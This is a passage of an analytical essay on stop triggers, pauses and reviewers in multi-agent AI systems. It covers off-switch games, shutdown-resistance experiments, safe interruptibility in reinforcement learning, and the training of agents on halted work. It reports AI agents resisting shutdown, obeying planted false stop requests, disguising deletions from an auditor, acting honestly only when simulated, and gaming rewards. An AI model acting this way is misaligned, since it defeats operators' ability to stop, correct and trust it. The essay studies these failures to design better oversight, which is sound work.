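| How much likelier an objection is if the deletion is harmful | Chance of harm after the objection | Value of acting at once | Best choice without a review | Reviewer accuracy at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% | 4 | Act | 67% |
| 2 times | 33% | 0 | Either | 50% |
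| 10 times | 71% | −11.4 | Withdraw | 83% |
| 35 times | 90% | −16.9 | Withdraw | 95% |

If the auditor objects to everything, its objection gives the database agent no information, so the result is the same as before. Waiting is most attractive when the auditor is moderately reliable, because its objection then leaves the agent unsure what to do. The auditor in the last row objects to 70% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, the error rates used earlier for false alarms. Its objection is so informative that the database agent should drop the deletion unless the lawyer is right more than 95% of the time.

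A trusted objection can therefore turn into a veto. If the database agent withdraws the deletion, the lawyer never sees the case, and nobody discovers that the auditor misread the notice. The company can prevent this by sending every objection to the reviewer, even when the stopped agent has withdrawn its action.

The reviewer must also judge independently of the objector. If the lawyer always sides with the auditor, she rejects every deletion it contests, so waiting for her decision has the same result as withdrawing the deletion but takes longer.

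### When the stopped agent knows something the reviewer does not

The database agent may also have information that the auditor and the lawyer both lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can then have a reason not to wait, even if it shares the human's goals and the human reasons perfectly.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant does not. The assistant asks another agent to write the deletion code, inspects it and learns whether it works on the old version or the new one, which the human cannot see. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

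| Operating system | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. But this blocks old-version code on the old system, where it would have worked. The best plan is for the assistant to run old-version code immediately and wait only with new-version code, which raises the average to 1.75.

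The assistant can always wait without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less.

Garber and colleagues show this with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0). When the human sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time, for an average payoff of 1. When she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait with one kind of code and run the other immediately, for an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. The human's better information lets the two divide the work in a way that has a higher average payoff and involves less waiting.

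Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it less willing to wait. If it can report everything it has observed, it can always wait. But Garber and colleagues construct games where a single additional message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. A company should therefore not assume that allowing a stopped agent to send a slightly longer message will make the agent more willing to wait.

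Suppose the database agent knows of a snapshot that contains the full edit history. The stop message includes the auditor's evidence but doesn't mention the snapshot, so the lawyer may reject a harmless deletion. The database agent should be able to attach a reply that points her to the snapshot. Even then, if the agent is certain and right, the pause delays its work without benefiting it. The pause protects the company in cases where the agent is certain but wrong, for instance because the snapshot is corrupt.

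The model has a single round and doesn't account for any harm caused by waiting. Garber and colleagues also don't establish how often their surprising examples occur outside the model.

### Two agents that can ask for supervision

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for it. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, so they do not know what their combined choices will be worth. The human gives the best instruction with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise.

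A game is called corrigible when it has a single Nash equilibrium and both agents ask the human in it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A game with two equilibria would not count as corrigible if the agents asked the human in only one of them.

One of their examples could describe two industrial robots that are unsure which resource each should process. They share a payoff between 1 and 4, and in each possible game each robot has a best action whatever the other does. If the two games are equally likely and both robots ask, they receive 4 when the human is right and 1 when the human is wrong. If one robot stops asking and takes its safer action, the averages become 3.5 and 2. Asking is therefore better when

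4*p* + (1 − *p*) > 3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which again means *p* > 2/3. (That this matches the deletion example is a coincidence.) Above this level, asking is better for each robot whatever the other does, so the game is corrigible.

The result is less orderly when one of the possible games is harmonic, like rock-paper-scissors, where each player's best action depends on the other's. Dable-Heath and colleagues interpret this case as one where the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict. Both agents still ask the human in one region, but in another, an agent becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational.

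This may be because the agents choose at random in such an equilibrium. Each agent's probabilities must leave the other with no reason to change, so they depend on the other's payoffs. A less reliable human changes those payoffs and can make the first agent more likely to ask for help. The result means that an agent's frequent requests for help do not show that it has a good supervisor.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also examine an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. The defender can ask a human who has seen the attacker's move. If the human is always right, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs makes asking worthwhile. If the human answers at random, asking is never better than acting. With three actions instead of two, the defender asks under a narrower range of conditions, because an unreliable human's answer is less informative.

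These robots ask for guidance about their own actions, but neither can suspend the other's move, and the attacker does not know that the defender has a supervisor. A game about stop triggers would need to let the auditor object, let the database agent choose how to respond, and include a loss from false alarms. The auditor might then object too often because the database agent bears the delay. This cannot happen when each agent decides only whether to ask for guidance about its own actions.

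### Agents with no preference about when they stop

A theory based on uncertainty doesn't explain why an agent that is sure of itself would accept being stopped. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that would accept shutdown whatever they believed about the human's judgement. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he argues that denying useful agents every means of resisting shutdown would be difficult and costly, so designers should look for preferences that give agents no motive to resist.

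His argument starts from a theorem about an agent that can affect whether somebody presses a shutdown button. As Thorstad describes it, the theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and cares about the consequences of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Under these conditions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen if it kept running, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what would happen after shutdown.

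Thornley proposes an agent that lacks a preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. It still has preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so it can try to do its job well for as long as it runs.

This differs from ordinary indifference. An agent that is indifferent between running for one hour and running for two would choose two hours if somebody added a small reward to that option. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so a small benefit from finishing the migration would not give it a reason to delay its own shutdown.

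*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length at random and doing well at whichever length it gets. The paper reports that the trained agents behaved this way in new environments and were significantly less likely to make a sacrifice to change when they were shut down.

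Thorstad mainly objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without these solutions.

The proposal also doesn't fully cover pauses. The database agent keeps running while the lawyer considers the deletion, so a pause doesn't necessarily change how long the agent runs. An agent with no preference between running for one hour and running for two could still prefer a two-hour run that includes the deletion to one that doesn't. To cover pauses, designers would have to remove the agent's preferences about when, or whether, a contested action takes effect.

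### Agents that rank deference first

Nayebi's approach is to make deference more important than the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate values, in this order:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that remove future options.
5. Do the task well.

The agent adds up its scores on these values, but the weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failing to wait. Suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20. Weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the worst irreversible action scores −1 on the fourth value. The agent would then lose 166 points by acting at once instead of waiting, and could gain at most 165 from truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined.

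Under Nayebi's theorem for a single decision, this agent waits even if it is certain and the reviewer is often wrong. It also waits regardless of what it and the reviewer each know, so extra information cannot produce the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

But an agent that always waits can still do harm. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to humans implies the other. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human always switches the agent off when its action would be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. If the lawyer is right only 30% of the time, waiting on the deletion is worth −0.4, less than acting or withdrawing, but Nayebi's agent would still wait.

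The main difficulty is teaching a real model these values. Nayebi shows that small errors in learning and planning lead to only a small chance of failure, and says that the remaining problem is to learn accurate measures from good data. An agent whose measure of deference was trained on human shutdown requests might not recognise another agent's objection as a request to wait. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, although it is possible to check over a fixed number of steps.

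If the database agent ranked another agent's objections first, it would follow a faulty auditor as readily as a reliable one. It should instead rank waiting for the reviewer first, and let the system decide which objections are authentic.

### How strong the case for resistance is

Thorstad doubts that agents would resist shutdown catastrophically because he finds assumptions and evidence missing from the arguments that they would. A familiar argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal, so almost any agent will try to stay on. Thorstad answers that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Shutdown can serve one goal while frustrating another, so whether the agent resists depends on how it weighs them.

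He gives the example of a dog that drops something unpleasant when its owner asks. The dog would normally rather eat the thing, but its preference changes once the owner asks. An agent could likewise prefer to delete the old table in general but prefer to wait after an objection. It would have to care about the request itself, which conflicts with the assumption in Thornley's theorem that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button.

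Thorstad also drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because shutting itself down might be right when its actions would lead to disaster. This suits a stop trigger, since the database agent should be able to pause itself if it discovers that its own script deletes the wrong table.

For a company running agents, the weakness of his reply is that it concerns existential catastrophe. He expects even critics of his opponents to grant that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. A company could lose its evidence to an agent whose resistance doesn't threaten humanity.

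### Experiments on shutdown

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports resistance rates between 88% and 95% for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

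The exact instruction made a large difference. According to Thorstad, telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction to comply took priority over all others. Yet Schlatter and colleagues report that some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

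DeepMind's interpretability team found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to comply, and also when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that confusion about the instructions caused some of the original behaviour. It also supports using a stop message that states exactly what the stopped agent should do next.

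A newer study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers more tasks and more recent models. It tested how models respond to a shutdown request inserted partway through a recorded agent session. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. Seven models each received six different requests at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from a trusted operator.

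Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Rates were much higher in separate tests without the signature check, where the request arrived as ordinary text. Biyani and colleagues also planted false shutdown requests in files and query results, where the correct response was to ignore them. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

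| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | False requests obeyed, without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

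If stop requests are unsigned, a model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for an attacker. Gemini obeyed nearly all genuine requests and most false ones. Qwen and Claude ignored almost all the false requests, but also many genuine ones. A stop trigger therefore needs authentication to get agents to comply with genuine requests, as well as to keep attackers from stopping them.

Authentication did not remove every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A common stated reason was that the task came first, which accounted for 26% of the failures on SWE-chat and 22% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, where 14% of the failures cited work that was nearly finished, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the beginning of a session to 1.2% near the end. A deletion at the end of a migration is the kind of step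 where this could matter. (The stated reasons may not be the real causes, and half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no reason at all.)

The scoring may make some models look more resistant than they were. The harness offered an option to postpone the shutdown, and Biyani and colleagues counted every use of it as non-compliance. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model selected that option even though it had agreed to stop and had not asked for more time, so it may have misunderstood the option's label.

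Other features of the study could make the models look safer than they are. It tested how they responded to a request that had already arrived, so it would not detect an agent that tried to stop a request from arriving. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models rated how much the transcripts resembled an evaluation, and the benchmark sessions scored about 0.95 and 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the SWE-chat sessions.

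### How far shutdown results apply to a pause

An agent loses less from a pause than from a shutdown, so the off-switch game predicts that it will resist a pause less. Suppose the database agent values the rest of the migration at 50, believes that nobody else would finish it, and faces a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. The reviewer has a 26% chance of rejecting the deletion. If a rejection only cancels the deletion, waiting is worth 6.8, more than the 4 from acting. If a rejection also shuts the agent down, the agent loses an average of 13 from the rest of the migration, which lowers the value of waiting to −6.2.

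Self-preservation also gives an agent less reason to resist a pause, because the agent survives it. But the experiments suggest that agents that carry on often cite unfinished work, and a pause leaves work unfinished. In ShutdownMod, compliance was best in all three sources when agents were told in the request that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the result. A paused deletion may still go ahead, so the agent does not have this reason to stop.

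None of the six requests in ShutdownMod was a temporary hold. The closest evidence comes from the halt notices described earlier, which some models ignored mid-task, but those were also instructions to end the whole operation.

A pause can also be harder to obey because it lasts. An agent that has shut down has no further decisions to make, whereas the database agent may take 100 more steps while the lawyer reads the notice. If it had a 0.1% chance of returning to the deletion at each step, independently of the others, the chance that it would do so before the decision would be about 10%. Long tasks add a further risk that the agent loses track of the pause. The harness should therefore repeat the hold in the agent's instructions at every step until the reviewer decides. (Whether repeated pauses teach an agent to avoid them is a question about learning.)

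Models in the shutdown experiments also received instructions that claimed to come from an operator, whereas the auditor is a colleague with no right to command the database agent. The database agent might treat the auditor's objection as one more opinion to weigh against finishing the job. To avoid this, the harness can check the objection and then issue the hold under its own signature, with the auditor's reasons attached. The database agent can disagree with those reasons in its reply to the lawyer and still wait for her decision.

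## Agents that learn from being interrupted

A database agent that waits for the lawyer may behave differently after many pauses if its developers keep training it on its own work. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. It can therefore learn to avoid pauses, for example by hiding what it is about to do, or to trigger them when a pause would prevent a low reward.

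Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and the owner then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. If we ignore the walk to the door, a trip outside has an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the owner did not intend.

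### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with a scheme that has three parts:

- The initiation function *I* determines when to interrupt. It could equal 1 when an operator sends a signed message, and 0 otherwise.
- The number *θ*ₜ limits how often interruptions take effect. If *I* equals 1 at step *t*, the agent is interrupted with probability *θ*ₜ.
- The interruption policy *π*ᴵᴺᵀ determines what the agent does in the meantime, such as backing away from a danger or standing still.

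If *π* is the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, then under this scheme it takes action *a* with probability

*θ*ₜ*I* × *π*ᴵᴺᵀ(*a*) + (1 − *θ*ₜ*I*) × *π*(*a*).

For the deletion, *I* would equal 1 while the auditor's authenticated stop was in effect, and *π*ᴵᴺᵀ would leave the old table alone. The scheme changes the agent's behaviour but not its observations, so the training data look as if the agent had decided to wait.

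An agent that must always stop at the same point never learns what would have happened next. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let *θ*ₜ start below 1 and approach 1 over time. One of their schedules is *θ*ₜ = 1 − *c*′/log *t*, where *c*′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c*′ = 1, about 7% of stops would still fail after a million steps. That failure rate is unacceptable for a real customer table, so a company would have to train the agent on copies.

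An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. More precisely, let *V*\*ₜ be the expected future reward of the best policy from step *t* onwards if no more interruptions occur, and *V*ₜ that of the policy the agent has learned. The definition requires

*V*\*ₜ − *V*ₜ → 0 as *t* → ∞,

in the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. (A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish.) The agent should end up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It does not need to want the interruption, because the scheme imposes it.

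#### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new target. If the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, the targets are:

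- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the database agent can request the deletion openly or hide it in a clean-up script. A completed open deletion earns a reward of 10, but the auditor pauses half of the open requests and the lawyer rejects all of the paused ones, so those earn nothing. Using the script takes more work, so it earns 7, but nobody notices the deletion. With no discounting, Q-learning values the open request at 10, since the best next action after a pause is still to delete the table. Sarsa averages the completed deletions with the forced waits, so it values the open request at 5 and learns to use the script.

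Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps exploring, and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by having the agent draw *a*′ from its own policy when it updates its estimates, instead of using the action that the interruption forced on it. This version, Safe-Sarsa, again assigns the open request a value of 10.

#### Algorithms that learn to get around a supervisor

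Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the quantity it tries to maximise, not on whether it learns about the policy it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that a version of Sarsa like Orseau and Armstrong's ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. This version still learns about the policy it follows, whereas Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another.

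They also tested evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. In a small grid world where a supervisor could stop the agent from moving, evolution strategies and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the off switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not.

In another test, an agent could do a real task honestly for a reward of 2 or exploit a loophole for 3. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation, and if the agent cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task with a penalty of 3. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to be honest in the simulation and cheat in the real task in all 100 training runs. Agents trained with Q-learning kept trying to cheat in both, and the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's outcome is better despite the lower reward, because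 it shows the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

Developers usually train language-model agents with methods that directly raise the reward of whole attempts. In this respect, these methods resemble evolution strategies more than Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, so their guarantee may not cover a company's database agent.

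### The two cars

In a multi-agent system, one agent can also learn from what happens when another is interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from rewards for arriving quickly and small penalties for driving too close to the vehicle ahead.

Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob never interrupts his car. But Adam does not brake when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore earns more by following too closely, even after the small penalty. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he doesn't dare. The cars have in effect learned to prevent him from braking, even though his brakes still work.

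Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this. Such an algorithm can disregard interruptions of Bob's car, but Bob's car is never interrupted. It learns from the slow traffic in front of it, which it cannot distinguish from any other feature of the road. Orseau and Armstrong's results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each outcome. This assumption fails when the outcome also depends on another agent that is learning or being interrupted.

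The same could happen in the migration. Suppose the auditor often pauses the database agent but never the coder. If pauses delay the whole job, the coder might learn to deliver its scripts just before a deadline, when a pause would be most disruptive. The threshold formula given earlier would then require the auditor to be more confident that the action is harmful before objecting, so it would have less reason to use the stop trigger, even though the trigger would still work.

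### Safe interruptibility for a group

El Mhamdi and colleagues needed a different definition for groups than for single agents, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and most learning algorithms are not guaranteed to reach the best behaviour in a group. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, instead protects the learning process. Its two conditions must hold for any initiation function and any interruption policy.

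1. Exploration continues despite interruptions. Some sequence *θ*ₜ approaches 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.

2. Value updates do not depend on interruptions. For every agent *i*,

P(*Q*⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = *Q* | *Q*⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, *Q*⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *θ*) = P(*Q*⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = *Q* | *Q*⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, *Q*⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *m* is the number of agents, *Q*⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ is agent *i*'s table of estimates at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the state and *a*ₜ is the action whose value the agent is learning. The equation means that if we know the tables, the state and the action, the probability of interruption gives no further information about what the agent will learn from this step.

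This protects each update but not the final result. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others. If a group of agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may push it towards one of them.

#### Agents that see every action

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a group satisfies the definition if every agent sees what all the others do, learns a value for each combination of actions, keeps exploring, and uses an update rule that does not depend on the interruptions, such as Q-learning. When Adam's car brakes, the outcome is the same whether Adam or the car's software was responsible, so Bob's car can learn what happens when Adam's car brakes without also learning how often Adam takes over.

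The difficulty is the number of combinations. If five agents can each take ten actions, there are 100,000 joint actions in every state, compared with ten for an agent that considers only its own actions.

#### Agents that see only their own actions

Such agents can fail even in a simple game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. An interruption forces A to choose 0 and B to choose 1.

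Suppose B currently prefers 1, but explores with probability *ε* by choosing at random. If A chooses 0, it gets the reward only if B also chooses 0. For this to happen, B must avoid interruption, explore and happen to pick 0, which has probability

(*ε*/2)(1 − *θ*).

With *ε* = 0.2, A is rewarded 10% of the time if there are no interruptions and 1% of the time if *θ* = 0.9. A's estimate for choosing 0 therefore depends on how often somebody interrupts B, which violates the second condition.

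The distortion is easier to see if B prefers 0. A's chance of a reward for choosing 0 then falls from 90% to 9%. A would learn to avoid a good choice only because its partner is often interrupted. Similarly, a tester could learn that careful checks are worthless if the auditor keeps pausing the deletion that follows them.

#### Removing interrupted experience

El Mhamdi and colleagues address this by telling every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and deleting the interrupted steps from the training data. In the matching game, A's chance of a reward in the remaining data is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second, whatever the value of *θ*. They prove that this method works in general for agents that see only their own actions, given enough exploration and a suitable update rule.

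For the two cars, it would remove the steps in which Adam brakes, so Bob's car would no longer have a reason to accept the penalty for following too closely.

The remedy discards a lot of data in a large group. If each of five agents is interrupted in 5% of steps, independently of the others, about 23% of the steps are discarded for every agent.

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Finite states and full observation

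El Mhamdi and colleagues assume a finite number of states, all of which the agents can observe. Language-model agents meet neither assumption in practice, because the text an agent has read hardly ever repeats exactly and the database agent has not seen the auditor's notice.

Orseau and Armstrong show that a finite number of states is not essential in principle. They prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself.

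Real agents use neural networks instead of tables, so an update in one situation also changes their behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave this case open, but warn that a network may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into. They suggest training more often on experience from long uninterrupted periods.

#### Detectable interruptions

When one harness runs all the agents, it can record every pause, but the effects of a pause are harder to trace. If the deletion waits overnight, the old server closes late and the planner misses a deadline the next afternoon. The missed deadline remains even after the paused step is removed. An agent that could observe the whole state could attribute the delay to the pause, but one that sees only its own work might attribute it to its last action.

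#### Interruptions that depend on the action or its result

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the decision to interrupt depends on what happened before the agent chooses its next action, whereas an auditor objects after reading the proposed action. Langlois and Everitt's version of the Q-learning result also covers interruptions that depend on the proposed action, but removing interrupted data does not handle them. Suppose the auditor in the matching game pauses B whenever B is about to choose 0. In the remaining data, B always chooses 1, so A learns that choosing 0 never earns anything.

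Removing data also misleads agents when an interruption depends on how an action is turning out. Suppose a copying script fails in 20 of 100 runs, and the auditor sees errors and stops 15 of the failing runs. If the company deletes the data from those 15 runs, 5 failures remain among 85 runs. The database agent would then learn that the script fails about 6% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing data can cause this bias, as do El Mhamdi and colleagues.

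### How companies train on rejected work

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. Companies that train coding assistants on their users' reactions assume the opposite. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a training system that turns a user's decision to accept or reject a suggestion into an immediate reward.

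*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two problems with this kind of training at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. In one, Cursor's model, Composer, sometimes produced invalid requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded these examples, so Composer learned to produce broken requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken requests as failures.

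Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Asking is often sensible, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop. Cursor noticed this and changed the reward. Without that change, the model would have made far fewer edits.

This is a company's brief account of its own product, and no human or other agent halts a task in it. But it suggests what could happen if a company discarded paused work. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and the database agent expects to fail 80% of the time, its average score would be −0.6. It could do better by provoking a pause that removes the attempt from the record.

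Little published work from 2025 or 2026 examines how developers score halted or rejected runs when training language-model agents, or whether that scoring changes how the agents later respond to oversight. Cullen and colleagues' training, described earlier, concerns when an agent shuts down, not how it treats a pause. Biyani and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show which part of training caused a response.

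When warned that it had nearly used up its token budget and should stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly. Training that rewards only finished work could encourage this reaction, although the wording of the warning could also explain it. In the tests without a signature check, the model carried on without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of the non-compliant responses. A company that penalised only explicit refusals would therefore miss most of the failures.

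### Should an agent learn from a pause?

The case against learning from pauses is strongest when pauses are unreliable. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, only about 1% of the pauses under the any-one rule stopped a harmful action. If training counted every pause as a failure, about 99% of those failures would be harmless actions. Even correct pauses could teach an agent to hide its actions better, as in the clean-up script example. An agent that doesn't learn from pauses keeps making its mistakes openly, which gives the company a chance to correct the agent's instructions or reward.

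But an agent that learns nothing may propose the same bad deletion in every migration, and the auditor must catch it each time. Langlois and Everitt found a related problem in a test where an agent could drink whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa, which had left the off switch alone, drank it because they ignore changes to their actions, whether a supervisor or the whisky causes them. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky.

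An agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that an agent with scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of downtime every night, should plan its work to limit the disruption, and they suggest that this case may need a completely different solution. The database agent should likewise learn to leave its work in a safe state before a likely pause.

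One compromise is to score a paused step as if it had earned the reward the agent expected. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky roughly describes Orseau and Armstrong's approach this way. The pause would then be neither a reward nor a punishment. An agent that expected to score −0.6 would still score −0.6, so it would gain nothing by provoking a pause, but it also wouldn't learn from a justified one.

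| How training scores a paused step | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|
| As a failure | To avoid pauses, by behaving better or by hiding its actions |
| Not at all, because the step is removed | To provoke pauses when it expects to fail |
| As the reward it expected | Nothing, so it may repeat the mistake |
| According to the reviewer's decision | To avoid actions that reviewers reject, or to avoid review |

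Scoring by the reviewer's decision seems the best of these, because it separates justified pauses from false alarms. An approved deletion should earn its full reward despite the delay, and a rejected one should count as a failure. If nobody reaches a decision, the company can use the expected reward.

This still leaves the agent an incentive to disguise harmful requests. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 if a harmful deletion goes through and −10 if the lawyer rejects it. If the auditor and the lawyer together stop 70% of open requests, the average reward for an open request is −4, and the agent learns not to make one. But if they stop only 10% of disguised requests, the average reward for a disguised request is 8.

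The company can reduce this incentive by later checking some actions that nobody paused. If it inspects 10% of them and replaces the reward for a harmful deletion with −100, the disguised request is worth about −1.9, assuming the inspectors recognise the disguise. If they also penalise harmless deletions by mistake, such a large penalty could make the agent too cautious to delete anything.

An agent can also learn from an interruption through written instructions instead of reward. After the lawyer rejects the deletion, the company could add a rule to the database agent's instructions to check for preservation notices before deleting customer records. The agent could follow it in the next migration without retraining, and the lawyer could correct the rule if it proved too broad.

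## Who reviews a pause

The database agent learns something useful from having a paused step scored by the reviewer's decision only if the reviewer usually decides well. The company therefore has to choose the reviewer carefully, limit what the reviewer may do, and provide enough evidence for a sound decision.

### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer of the deletion | Independence | Information | Speed | Accountability |
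|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor, which objected | None | Has the legal notice but may not know about backups | Seconds | One agent both raises and settles the stop |
| The database agent, which the auditor stopped | None | Knows the backups but not the notice | Seconds | The agent clears its own action |
| A third agent | Some, if it runs on a different model | Whatever the harness sends it | Seconds to minutes | Leaves written reasons, but an employee must answer for them |
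| A panel of different models | Somewhat more than a single agent | The same documents for every member | Minutes | A vote can hide who made the mistake |
| The company's lawyer | High | Can call colleagues and learn what no file contains | Hours | Can explain the decision to a court |

If the auditor reviewed its own objection, the pause would become a veto. The auditor should still be able to withdraw its objection, for example after learning that the lawyers have lifted the notice. Since a confident group can talk a model out of a correct view, the harness should accept a withdrawal only if the auditor cites new evidence.

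Letting the database agent decide would make the stop advisory, so its only role in the review should be to send the reviewer a reply.

A third agent with no stake in either position could review the pause. In its guide *Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends using an arbiter agent to settle conflicts. The arbiter acts only when another agent asks it to, follows separately stored rules, and sends a human any case it can't resolve. The guide suggests comparing confidence scores when decisions conflict. That would be a poor rule for the deletion, because the database agent may be very confident that the new database is complete without knowing that a lawsuit exists. The guide is a vendor's advice and offers no evidence about how well arbiters decide.

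A panel of models is less independent than its size suggests, because different models make many of the same errors. The majority can also outvote the only member that understands the notice. A panel works best for questions that every member can answer from the same documents, such as whether two tables match.

The lawyer is the best reviewer of the deletion, but reviewing every false alarm would take too much of her time. A third agent could release a paused action when a simple check shows that it can proceed, such as when the legal department's register lists the notice as withdrawn, and send the rest to her.

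### What the reviewer may do

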